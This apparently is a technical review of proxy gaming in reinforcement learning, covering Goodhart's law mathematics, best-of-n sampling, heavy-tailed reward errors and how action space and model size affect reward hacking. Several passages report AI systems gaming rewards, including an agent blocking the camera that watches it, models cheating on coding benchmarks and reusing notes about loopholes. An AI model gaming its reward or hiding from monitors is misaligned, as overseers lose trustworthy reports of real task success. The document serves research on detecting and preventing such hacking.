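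The insulin environment also shows why the penalty has to cover states as well as actions. A policy that gives slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step takes almost the same actions, but the patient's glucose eventually moves far outside the healthy range. In both this environment and the pandemic simulation, penalising only differences in actions didn't improve on the base policy.

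In a small enough environment, a designer can avoid the problem by checking the proxy in every state. A person could check the thermostat's 82 states in an afternoon. This is impossible for a language model, because a state includes all the text so far. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible responses of 100 fragments. The usual proxy is a reward model trained on people's comparisons of responses, and even a million comparisons would cover practically none of the possible responses. The proxy's reliability therefore depends on whether the reward model's judgments remain correct on responses unlike those it learned from.

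Good results on existing data don't establish that a reward model will be reliable during optimisation. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that accuracy on standard benchmarks can mislead, because training applies the reward model only to outputs the current policy generates. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) likewise says that a reward model must be reliable in the parts of the output space that optimisation "will actively seek out".

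*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) tested a reward model on responses that a language model produced during training. The experimenters separated the responses that the original model might plausibly have written from those it would not, and paired each response with one from the original model. They then checked whether the reward model preferred the better of the two, using a second reward model as the judge. On pairs with an implausible response, the tested reward model was right 58%, 62% and 59% of the time in three runs, where chance is 50%. Implausible responses made up a growing share as training went on, so the policy was moving towards the region where the proxy was least informative.

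The reward model in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) had an error that was easy to describe. It had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses that contained apologies. Rubrics, which are lists of criteria for marking an answer, can also fail as proxies on unfamiliar material. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained language models with rubrics and tested them on new tasks. On medical questions, the true score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 training steps and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising, to 72%. On science questions, the true score fell 22 points from its peak. None of these experiments varied the number of possible responses while keeping the amount of training data fixed, so although they are evidence that proxies fail on unfamiliar responses, they don't show that proxies fail more often when there are more possible responses.

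*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that a reward model fitted to the original policy's responses does not in general converge on the right estimate for a later policy, even with unlimited data of this kind. A model that can't fit every response well has to trade accuracy on some for accuracy on others, and the best trade-off differs between sets of responses. The paper's remedy is to retrain the reward model at intervals during training, giving more weight to old examples that the current policy would be likely to write, which improved results in summarisation and chatbot tasks. However, reweighting can't supply responses that the original policy never wrote, so somebody has to collect new judgments for those.

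## The size of the action space and the amount of search

A chatbot that writes 16 drafts of 100 tokens each and sends the one with the highest score has compared only 16 of about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible responses. People who argue that a large action space leads to proxy gaming often confuse the number of actions a system could take with the number it has tried.

The number of possible plans depends on how many actions the system can choose from at each step and how many steps it takes. A thermostat that switches its heater on or off every half hour has 2⁴⁸ possible plans for a day, or about 281 trillion. Giving the heater four settings instead of two would square that number, and so would planning for two days instead of one.

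These changes may not affect proxy gaming equally. Heater settings of 1,000 and 1,010 watts warm a room almost identically, so a proxy that overrates one will overrate the other by nearly the same amount. Finer control therefore adds many plans but few new errors. A new kind of action, such as opening a window, may introduce new errors. The amount of search, meaning the number of plans the system compares, can change even when the available actions stay the same.

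### How selection picks out errors

Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an encyclopedia article on AI alignment, explains why more options might lead to more gaming. Even if a proxy is right on average about every option, the option with the highest score is probably one that the proxy overrates. The more options the system considers, the larger this overestimate tends to be. Gradient training works without listing the options individually, but it also moves towards whatever the proxy overrates.

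We can calculate how fast the error grows. Suppose a plan consists of d yes-or-no choices, so there are n = 2ᵈ plans. Suppose also that the proxy's error X on each plan is drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Let M be the largest of these errors.

For any positive number t, eᵗᴹ is at most the sum of eᵗˣ over all the plans, because M is one of the errors. For a Gaussian error, the average of eᵗˣ is exp(t²σ²/2), so the average of eᵗᴹ is at most n · exp(t²σ²/2). Because the exponential curve bends upwards, e raised to t times the average of M can't exceed the average of eᵗᴹ. Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

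average of M ≤ (ln n)/t + tσ²/2.

The right-hand side is smallest when t = √(2 ln n)/σ, where it equals σ√(2 ln n). Since n = 2ᵈ,

average of M ≤ σ√(2d ln 2) ≈ 1.18σ√d.

Going from 20 choices to 2,000 increases the number of plans from about a million to a number with 603 digits, but it raises the limit only from 5.3σ to 53σ. The same limit also applies to correlated errors, which usually stay further below it.

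The search also picks out plans that are truly good. If the true value V is Gaussian, independent of the error X, and has the same variance as X, then on average half of the winning score is true value. More generally, that share is the variance of V divided by the variance of V + X. The table shows averages for the equal-variance case, in units of σ, if the system compares every plan.

| Yes-or-no choices | Plans | Winner's score | Winner's true value | Best true value available |
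|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |
| 100 | about 10³⁰ | 16.3 | 8.2 | 11.5 |

The score overstates the winner's true value by 0.4 in the first row and by about 8 in the last. The gap between the winner's true value and the best available also grows, but that value never drops as the number of plans increases. It stays at about 71% of the best available.

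Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extend the Gaussian case to errors that depend on the goal. If the goal has variance a, the error has variance b and their covariance is c, the real share of a very high score is

(a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

They prove that when a is greater than b, the goal rises without limit as selection becomes stricter. The correlation between score and goal approaches zero among the highest-scoring options, but the goal is still very high. They call this the benign form of Goodhart's law.

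The condition on the variances matters. If a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the share is −0.25, so each extra point of score lowers the goal by a quarter of a point. Selection does harm from the start because the proxy overrates bad options so strongly.

### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling makes the amount of search easy to control. The system draws n outputs from a starting policy, gives each a proxy score and returns the one with the highest score. OpenAI found that this method can compete with reinforcement learning. For WebGPT, which browses the web to answer questions, choosing the best of 64 answers worked better than the reinforcement learning version, perhaps partly because the 64 attempts visited many more websites.

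The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the usual measure of how far a new policy has moved from the starting policy. For each output, we take the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the new policy to its probability under the starting policy, then average over the new policy's outputs. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

For best-of-n, we can rank all possible outputs by proxy score on a scale from 0 to 1. An output at rank u becomes n · uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as before, because the other n − 1 draws must all rank below it. The average logarithm is ln n plus (n − 1) times the average of ln u among winners, which is −1/n. The distance is therefore

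ln n − (n − 1)/n.

For 64 samples, this is about 3.2 nats. The size of the output space doesn't appear in the formula, which assumes that outputs never tie. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the formula gives an upper bound in general. For example, if the starting policy has only two equally likely outputs, the distance can't exceed 0.69 nats, however large n is.

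If a starting policy were equally likely to give any of 10⁴⁷⁰ responses, a policy that always gave one of them would be about 1,082 nats away from it. Optimisation can become harmful at a much smaller distance. In OpenAI's experiments with tasks such as summarisation, reinforcement learning typically reached about 10 nats before the true objective began to decline. Best-of-n would need around 60,000 samples to reach the same distance.

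The output space still matters because search can only find outputs that are in it. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves that a fault confined to a fraction δ of outputs at the top of the proxy's ranking can change the result of best-of-n by at most nδ times the range of true values. If one output in a million is a loophole, 64 samples have at most a 0.0064% chance of including it, while a million samples have a 63% chance. Adding actions may create the loophole, but the system's chance of finding it depends on the amount of search.

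### Errors with heavy tails

The Gaussian results depend on extreme errors being very rare. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the chance of exceeding a value x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. Financial returns are a standard example. Thomas Kwa and Drake Thomas wrote a series of blog posts on how heavy-tailed errors affect a proxy, and later developed the posts into a paper with Adrià Garriga-Alonso.

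*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models optimisation as raising a score threshold and choosing at random among the outputs that exceed it. The score is the true value plus an independent error. The paper proves that if the error is heavy-tailed and the true value has a sufficiently lighter tail, the average true value of the chosen outputs eventually returns to the average for all outputs. If the error's tail is lighter than any exponential and the true value has no upper limit, the average true value of the chosen outputs rises without limit.

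When a score is the sum of true value and error, the tails of their distributions determine whether a high score tends to come from both or almost entirely from one. We can measure how unlikely each contribution is by the negative logarithm of its probability density, ignoring constants, and add the results. A lower total means a more likely combination. For a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the measure is half the square of the contribution. A score of 10 then has a total of 50 if error supplies all of it, but only 25 if true value and error supply 5 each, so most high scores are a mixture. If the density is proportional to e^(−√x) instead, the measure is √x, which gives 3.2 for a single contribution of 10 and 4.5 for two contributions of 5. A high score is then more likely to come almost entirely from one source, and if one source has a heavier tail, it will be that one.

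Gui and colleagues show what happens when the true value has an upper limit. In the simplest case, half the outputs are correct and worth 1, and the rest are wrong and worth 0. The table gives the share of correct outputs among those that score above a threshold, for three kinds of error. The Gaussian error has a standard deviation of 1. The Laplace error has an exponential tail with scale 1. The power-law error is always at least 1 and exceeds any larger x with probability 1/x³.

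| Threshold | Gaussian error | Laplace error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87% | 73% | 89% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 66% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 58% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 73% | 51% |

A correct output scores one point higher than a wrong one before errors are added. With Gaussian errors, this advantage matters more as the threshold rises. With Laplace errors, it always makes correct outputs e times as likely to pass as wrong ones. With power-law errors, one point makes hardly any difference at a threshold of 100, because errors of 99 and 100 are almost equally common. Gui and colleagues prove that the same three outcomes occur for any true value with an upper limit, provided the error is independent of the true value.

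With the power-law proxy, the result gets worse after a peak but does not fall below its starting level. "Catastrophic" is therefore a strong word for what the theorem by Kwa and colleagues describes, since the system ends up no worse than if it had chosen at random. However, all the optimisation is wasted, and stopping earlier would have given a better result.

Heavy tails also make the distance from the starting policy a less reliable measure of pressure. Kwa and colleagues prove that a policy can then achieve an arbitrarily high average proxy score while staying arbitrarily close to the starting policy. With the power-law error, suppose a policy produces an output with an error above a million once in every 100,000 responses. This adds at least 10 to the average error but moves the policy only about 0.0003 nats, while best-of-2 can move it 0.19 nats.

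Best-of-n can select an extreme output only after drawing it. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that for one broad class of heavy-tailed scores, the average best-of-n score grows no faster than a power of ln n. The class includes tails like e^(−√x) but not power laws.

### Why independence is doubtful

A real proxy's errors are unlikely to be independent of the true value. Arbital gives the example of an AI that learns to maximise smiles as a proxy for happiness. It could fill the world with microscopic smiling faces, in which case the proxy's error would be enormous and there would be no happiness.

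Kwa and colleagues acknowledge the problem and give a counterexample in which the error averages zero and has light tails at every level of true value. The true value is Gaussian with standard deviation 1. The proxy has a Gaussian error with standard deviation 2 when the true value is between −1 and 1, and is exact otherwise. A proxy score above 6 is about a million times more likely to come from a mediocre output with a large positive error than from an excellent output.

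They give the limiting true value as 0, but it should be 1, because Gaussian errors still favour the best of the mediocre outputs. This correction doesn't undermine their point that making the proxy more accurate about excellent outputs made the result of extreme optimisation worse. If the error had been equally large for every output, the true value would have risen without limit.

Unequal errors can also push the goal below its starting level. In another of Arbital's examples, five options are worth $10 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $2. Five others are worth −$20 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. The option with the highest estimate is one of the bad ones about 90% of the time. Gui and colleagues found the same effect in simulations with up to 512 candidates. When errors were larger for worse outputs, best-of-n could do worse than random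 choice, even with a proxy whose ranking accuracy was 83%.

How much search it takes to cause harm depends on how unequal the errors are. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, consider correct and wrong answers whose scores follow two different Gaussian distributions. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, best-of-n improves at first and then deteriorates. The highest-scoring wrong answer catches up with the highest-scoring correct one at roughly

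n = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)),

where μ_c and μ_w are the average scores of correct and wrong answers, and σ_c and σ_w are their standard deviations. If correct answers lead by one point and have a standard deviation of 1, a standard deviation of 1.5 for wrong answers puts this crossover at about 7 samples. At 1.25 it comes at about 3,000, and at 1.1 at about 5 × 10²¹, which no system will ever draw.

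Dependence between the error and the goal can reverse the usual advice that lighter tails are safer. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguished a weak form of the law, in which too much optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They proved that the tail of the error determines which form occurs. Majka and El-Mhamdi then constructed a case in which large errors occur mainly where the goal is low. As the score rises, the goal falls towards its minimum, and it falls faster when the error has a lighter tail. With one setting of the tail, the average goal is roughly 1/100 of its starting level once the score passes 10, and with a lighter tail it is roughly 1/1,000.

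### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues examined the scores that two open reward models gave to tens of thousands of random or machine-written texts. Most of the evidence suggested that the scores had light tails, although one test was ambiguous. Other researchers had already found that optimising against small reward models eventually lowers the true reward. Kwa and colleagues suggest that this happens because error and true value are dependent, which seems more plausible than an explanation based on heavy tails that nobody has observed.

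Yano and colleagues' results support this view. They used six reward models to score 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model, mostly in mathematics and programming. Correct responses had higher average scores, but the scores of wrong responses often varied more, and in some settings accuracy declined as the number of samples grew. Yano and colleagues also tested a rule that estimates the crossover from the scores alone and stops sampling there. Where accuracy would otherwise have declined, the rule improved it and reduced computation.

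Gui and colleagues found that such failures were uncommon in a public dataset with 32 responses per prompt. They tested 13 reward models on five kinds of task, for a total of 65 combinations. The top-scoring eighth of responses was correct less often than the average response in only six combinations, all of which involved writing code. One reward model did best with two samples and lost 6 percentage points of accuracy by 32. Three others gave worse results than choosing at random, by up to 17 points. The other combinations may still fail with more search, because 32 responses per prompt are too few to show what would happen with 32,000.

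### Experiments that vary the actions

Karwowski and colleagues tested the number of actions in their small artificial environments and found that more actions went with a smaller drop. In their fitted line, each additional action goes with a drop that is smaller by 0.00011 on a scale from 0 to 1. They describe the impact of the number of actions on the size of the drop as surprisingly significant, which could give the impression that more actions make proxy gaming worse. The published conference version and the preprint give the same figures.

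The negative slope means slightly less gaming with more actions, because elsewhere the paper treats a larger positive number as a larger drop, including in its finding that drops grow with the angle between proxy and goal. The paper's formula for the drop, read literally, gives negative numbers, which would reverse the meaning of the slope.

The correlation is about −0.06, so the number of actions accounts for roughly 0.4% of the variation. The p-value is below 0.00000001, which means the slope is unlikely to be exactly zero, but it doesn't measure how large the slope is. The result fits the theory of independent, light-tailed errors, in which more options widen the gap between score and true value without lowering the true value. It is weak evidence about real systems, where a new action may be a loophole instead of another random option. Alexander Pan and colleagues tested the fineness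 of actions directly, but their experiments also varied the size of the policy, so they belong in the discussion of policy parameters.

*MONA* (2025) varied the length of the action sequence needed to game a proxy. In one of its environments, an agent earns reward by pushing boxes into a hole, and it can earn more than it should by first blocking the camera that watches it. *MONA* increased the number of boxes needed to block the camera from one to three. The more boxes the agent needed, the further ahead training could optimise without producing the hack. Making the whole grid larger had no comparable effect, because it lengthened the honest route as well. So the length of the hack relative to the training horizon mattered, rather than the number of possible sequences.

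There is less evidence about tools. *Proof-of-Use* (2025) studied research agents that search for evidence before answering a question. An agent trained only on the format and correctness of its answers tended to overuse its tools when it had more of them. Adding an irrelevant tool also lowered its performance substantially. This could be proxy gaming, or the extra tools might have distracted the agent, and the experiment doesn't separate the two.

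Systems with the same tools can also behave differently. The 13 models in Thaman's benchmark faced the same tasks with the same available shortcuts, but they took a shortcut in anywhere from 0% of attempts (Claude Sonnet 4.5) to 13.9% (DeepSeek-R1-Zero). The number of available actions can't explain this difference, although training might.

Memory can reduce the search a system needs without adding any actions that affect the task. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* reports that when models could keep notes from one game to the next, those that had cheated once tended to cheat again. A model may need a thousand attempts to find a loophole but only one to use it again if its notes describe how.

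## The number of policy parameters

Adding parameters can change which policy training finds, even though it gives the policy no new actions and doesn't add to the things people care about. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, ran an early systematic test of whether adding parameters makes proxy gaming worse. They built four simulated environments, wrote nine faulty proxies for them, trained neural networks of different sizes on each proxy, and scored the results by the true reward. The largest network had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, depending on the environment.

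| Environment | What the policy observes | Actions | Proxies | Proxies for which larger networks earned less true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Positions and speeds of nearby cars | Acceleration, on a continuous scale | 4 | 3 |
| Epidemic | Results of daily testing | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Blood glucose | Four hours of glucose readings and insulin doses | Insulin dose, on a continuous scale | 1 | 1 |
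| River Raid, an Atari game | Screen pixels | 18 | 2 | 0 |

Larger networks did worse on the goal for five of the nine proxies. In four of the five, the true reward dropped suddenly from one network size to the next because the larger network behaved completely differently. Pan and colleagues call this a phase transition.

The kind of error in the proxy seems to have mattered. Four proxies measured the right things but gave them the wrong weights, and only one lowered the true reward. The other five substituted a different measure, left something out or measured only part of the road network, and four of those lowered the true reward. Nine cases are too few to establish a rule, but this fits the earlier finding that a mild error in the weights may do little harm.

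### Stopping on the ramp

The best-known case is a blocked on-ramp like the one in Laidlaw and colleagues' traffic simulation, again with average speed as the proxy for short journeys. The network controls some of the cars, and simulated human drivers control the others.

A merging car makes the cars behind it brake. Smaller networks learned to merge while slowing those cars only slightly, but larger networks learned to stop the merging car on the ramp. The cars on the highway, which greatly outnumber those on the ramp, then never had to brake, so the average speed rose even though the average journey took much longer.

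An invented example shows how average speed and average journey time can rise together. Suppose 20 cars are on the highway, one is on the ramp, and each has a kilometre to go. If the car on the ramp merges, all 21 travel at 27 metres per second and arrive after 37 seconds. If it stops, the other 20 travel at 30 metres per second and each save less than four seconds. The average speed, including the stopped car, rises to 28.6 metres per second. If the stopped car takes five minutes to arrive, the average journey is 46 seconds, and if it takes ten minutes, the average is 60. The average speed while it waits is the same in both cases, because a car can't go slower than zero. A stranded car can therefore lower the proxy only by a limited amount, however much it adds to the average journey time, which is the goal.

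A rule that always brakes needs only one number, so the smaller networks could presumably have expressed this gaming policy too. If so, the extra parameters only changed whether training found it.

The other cases look less like cheating. In the epidemic simulation, the controller can tighten, relax or maintain social distancing. One proxy counted public health and the economy but left out political cost. Larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. This did well on everything the proxy covered, but it meant restricting people when there were few visible signs of infection, which might cause unrest.

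In the glucose simulation, larger networks reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues defined the true goal as the lowest expected cost, with an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, and found that the larger networks' treatment cost more overall. Many doctors would consider it good medicine to use more insulin to reduce that risk, so the result counts as gaming only if cost is accepted as the goal.

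### What the comparison across environments can support

Larger networks gamed one of the epidemic controller's proxies even though the controller has only three actions. In River Raid, where there are 18 actions and the input is screen pixels, larger networks didn't lower the true reward under either proxy. One proxy rewarded the plane for surviving without shooting, while the true reward was the game score. Larger networks steered better, which raised both rewards because the plane survived longer and scored more points by passing checkpoints.

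These cases refute the claims that a small set of actions prevents gaming and that a high-dimensional input makes it inevitable. They can't show that dimension has no effect, because the environments also differ in their goals, proxies and training algorithms. A comparison within the epidemic simulation is more informative because the observations and the three actions stayed the same. Larger networks lowered the true reward when the proxy left out political cost, but not when it gave too little weight to health.

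Gaming also occurred in River Raid. Some networks exploited a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level, which earned a high score for peaceful survival. Under a proxy that gave too little weight to smooth flying, using a larger network did not lower the true reward, but more optimisation, through longer training, first raised it and then lowered it.

Pan and colleagues also varied the fineness of the actions in the traffic simulation, keeping the size of the policy network fixed. They rounded each acceleration to the nearest multiple of a step size. As they made the step smaller, the true reward fell while the proxy reward stayed roughly constant. Better information had a similar but weaker effect in the epidemic simulation, where more testing slightly lowered the true reward without clearly changing the proxy. This suggests that finer control can do harm. But it is an unusual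 kind of gaming, because the networks gained no proxy reward from it. They may simply have moved between policies with similar proxy rewards.

The paper describes all four variables as forms of "optimization power", which it defines as the effective search space of policies. That definition combines how many policies exist with how good the system is at finding high-scoring ones, and the experiment on network size can't separate the two.

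### Parameters in the policy and parameters in the proxy

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) came closer to separating policy size from proxy size in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Their proxy was a reward model with its own parameters, so they could vary the two sizes independently.

Because human judgments are expensive, Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and treated its score as the goal. They had it label 100,000 pairs of responses and used most of these to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling.

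In every case the goal rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the goal under reinforcement learning follows

R = d(α − β ln d),

and under best-of-n it follows R = d(α − βd). Here α describes the early gains and β describes how quickly they wear off. Setting the slope of the first formula to zero puts the peak at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the goal has risen by βd. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the peak comes at 7.4 nats and the gain is 1.36. If β falls to 0.4, the peak moves out to 20 nats and the gain rises to 1.79.

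Larger reward models had a smaller β, and α hardly changed under reinforcement learning. A proxy with more parameters could therefore be optimised further before performance on the goal began to fall.

Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found that size had almost no effect on overoptimisation. The larger policy started with better responses and had less to gain, but both reached their peak at nearly the same distance from the starting policy, with almost the same gap between proxy and goal. This surprised the researchers, who had thought a larger policy might overoptimise substantially faster. However, two sizes are a limited test, and they warn that neither policy was capable enough to manipulate the reward model.

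A reward model's robustness depends on more than its size. More training data also helped in the 2022 experiment, although *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the experiment produced no explicit law for the amount of data. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight public reward models with between 0.6 and 20 billion parameters on pairs of a good response and a hacked one. On average, the models scored the good response higher in 68% to 84% of pairs, and the 20-billion-parameter model did worse than models of 3 and 8 billion on most kinds of attack. Unlike the proxies in the 2022 experiment, these models came from different developers and were trained on different data.

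The two 2022 papers, which seem to disagree about policy size, compared different things. Gao and colleagues compared policies at equal distances from their starting points. Pan and colleagues trained networks of each size on the proxy, and the larger ones often reached a higher proxy reward. Both results make sense if extra parameters can let a policy optimise the proxy further but don't change how much harm a given amount of optimisation does. The starting points also differed, since both language models in Gao's study could already write fluent answers before optimisation began, while a small traffic network has to learn to drive from nothing.

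### Parameters as a stand-in for capability

If the number of parameters matters because it makes a system more capable, adding parameters could either increase or reduce gaming. A more capable system is better at finding loopholes, but also at doing the task properly.

Suppose a model first tries to solve a task honestly and succeeds with probability p. If it fails, it finds a shortcut with probability q, so it games the proxy in a fraction (1 − p)q of its attempts.

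| | Honest success, p | Finds a shortcut, q | Share of attempts gamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, easy task | 0.2 | 0.5 | 40% |
| Large model, easy task | 0.8 | 0.9 | 18% |
| Small model, hard task | 0 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Large model, hard task | 0.1 | 0.9 | 81% |

The large model games less on the easy task and more on the hard one. In real experiments, the effect of size should therefore depend on which tasks the experimenters choose.

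In several recent experiments, larger or more capable models gamed their rewards less. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained four sizes of the same vision-language model to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. One reward was based only on the form of the output and strongly encouraged refusals. A better one also depended on whether the output contained keywords from a reference answer. A third added points for mentioning things in the image and penalties for inventing them, but these were also determined by keywords. The table shows the share of responses that a much larger model classified as reward hacking.

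| Reward | 2 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form only | 42.6% | 33.2% | 19.1% | 18.3% |
| Form and answer | 25.5% | 16.6% | 14.5% | 11.9% |
| Form, answer and image keywords | 27.7% | 20.0% | 17.2% | 14.1% |

For the smallest model, switching to the better reward helped more than doubling the number of parameters would have, but less than quadrupling it. The third reward, in the last row, covered one more thing that people care about, but measured it so badly that models could collect points by naming objects, and hacking increased at every model size.

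Increasing model size did not eliminate proxy gaming. With the worst reward, more than half of the largest model's responses were worse than before reinforcement learning. The effect of size also depended on the training algorithm. Yao and colleagues ran a stress test that rewarded one exact refusal phrase and penalised everything else. As model size increased from 2 to 8 billion parameters, the hacking rate fell from 67% to 46% with one algorithm and stayed at 67% to 68% with another. All four models and the judge belong to one family, so other families might behave differently.

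Results from coding benchmarks are similar but less consistent. *SpecBench* (2026) found less reward hacking in models that scored higher on a general knowledge test, and more in tasks that needed longer programs. In *EvilGenie* (2025), more capable reasoning models from Anthropic hacked less often, but OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5 hacked at a higher rate on ambiguous problems. *EvilGenie* can't rule out that hacking has moved to harder tasks, as it does in the example above.

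The number of parameters is a poor predictor of cheating, since models of similar size can behave very differently. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), some models with 7 to 8 billion parameters hardly cheated, while others learned to cheat most of the time. Cheating tended to begin when the true reward stopped rising or started to fall, which suggests that models learned to cheat once honest improvement became difficult. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train on human preferences without a separate reward model, and found that smaller models relied more on simple features such as the length of an answer.

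Gaming may even be predictable without looking at the parameters. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on programming problems with known loopholes. Their simulator contains no model weights. For each problem, it tracks only the chances that the model will answer correctly, hack or do something else, and how each training step changes those chances. They fitted it to ten runs of the small model and used it to predict the first training step at which at least half of the large model's attempts would be hacks. The typical error was 11.3%. Estimates from five actual runs of the large model had an error of 23.5%, because repeated runs vary so much.

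The simulator needed a sample of the large model's behaviour before training and a list of behaviours to look for. It would not have predicted a trick that nobody had thought of, such as stopping on the ramp. With the number of parameters fixed, the timing of the takeover still depended on the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of attempts per problem. More attempts could make it happen earlier, as one would expect if the amount of search matters.

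### Training only a few numbers

Training can adjust far fewer parameters than a model contains. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a model's weights, trains two thin matrices and adds their product to a weight matrix. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, a rank-1 adapter has 8,192 adjustable parameters, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. TinyLoRA can use far fewer. It multiplies each adjustable parameter by a fixed random matrix and uses the sum of the results to change the frozen weights. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) explains that this can reduce everything a policy learns to a single number.

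*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026), which introduced TinyLoRA, reports that updates with very few trainable parameters often come close to the results of training the whole model and can take up less than a kilobyte. This works only with reinforcement learning on large models. Apparently the frozen model already contains most of the skill, and training only has to bring it out. If so, a few parameters may also be enough to bring out a habit of cheating.

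There is a good reason to prefer fewer adjustable numbers, but it concerns a different problem. Thirteen numbers of 16 bits each can take 2²⁰⁸ combinations of values. A standard statistical bound then says that, with 95% confidence, none of the resulting policies has an average score on 10,000 random training tasks that overstates its average on new tasks of the same kind by more than

√((208 ln 2 + ln 20) / 20,000) ≈ 0.09,

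if scores lie between 0 and 1. With 7 billion adjustable numbers, the same formula gives a limit far above 1, which guarantees nothing. But the bound compares the proxy on old tasks with the proxy on new ones. A coding agent that learned to write unreadable code that passes its tests would satisfy the bound perfectly, because it would go on passing tests.

Adding trainable parameters can make training go wrong. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on hard mathematics problems with adapters of different ranks. Performance was broadly stable at low ranks, declined at rank 64 and collapsed at 128 and above. The changes in the collapsed adapters were concentrated in a small fraction of the available directions. This was a single series of runs, though, and it showed a collapse in performance, whereas gaming raises the proxy score.

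Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, studied gaming directly by training a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with a loophole in the prompts. They compared the main direction in which the weights had moved by step 20 with the main direction by step 80. The similarity (1 means no change of direction) was around 0.8 in a run without hacking and roughly 0.2 lower in a run with hacking. In some layers of the hacking run, it fell below 0.1.

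They then tried to keep the model from learning to exploit the loophole. They first trained it briefly in the ordinary way on clean examples to find a few trusted directions for each weight matrix. Reinforcement learning could then change the matrix's output only along those directions. The table shows the true reward, measured without the loophole.

| Training | Peak | After one pass through the data | After two passes |
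|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.000 |
| 1 trusted direction | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| 5 trusted directions | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| 10 trusted directions | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

The restriction itself changed the true reward a great deal, but going from one direction to ten changed it little. This may mean that the choice of directions matters and their number doesn't. But Deng and colleagues don't report results for an equal number of random directions, so the improvement could also come from having fewer directions of any kind, or from slower learning.

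Other researchers also treat gaming in terms of direction. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) freezes the model and trains a single vector on examples in which the model commits to a hack. The vector then acts on the model's internal activations. This method makes sense only if one direction captures much of the behaviour.

### A theorem about parameter subspaces

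Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) make the most explicit case that the number of parameters matters, with a theorem in *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans*. They train a language model to translate planning problems from English into a formal language, so that a program called a solver can look for a plan. The proxy is based on whether the solver succeeds, so a model can game it by translating the problem into an easier one, for example by weakening its goal.

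Let J be the proxy reward and C the chance that the translation is correct. The theorem concerns the vector

g = ∇J − a∇C,

where ∇ stands for the list of slopes with respect to each parameter and a is a positive constant. A small step Δ in the parameters produces a gain of g·Δ, which Zhang and colleagues interpret as improvement in the proxy that correctness doesn't explain. Among all steps of length 1, the best for gaming points along g, and its gain is the length of g.

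They then assume that g is isotropic, meaning equally likely to point in any direction, and that each of its d entries is an independent Gaussian with standard deviation σ. The squared length of g averages σ²d, so the expected gain grows like

σ√d.

Four times as many parameters would double the gain. The theorem is therefore an argument for using one model to write, judge and repair translations. If judging and repairing depend on every direction in the shared parameters, a step that affects neither can change only the parameters used solely for writing. These are about 1.67% of the total, so the gain would be about 7.7 times smaller than with a separate writing model of the same size.

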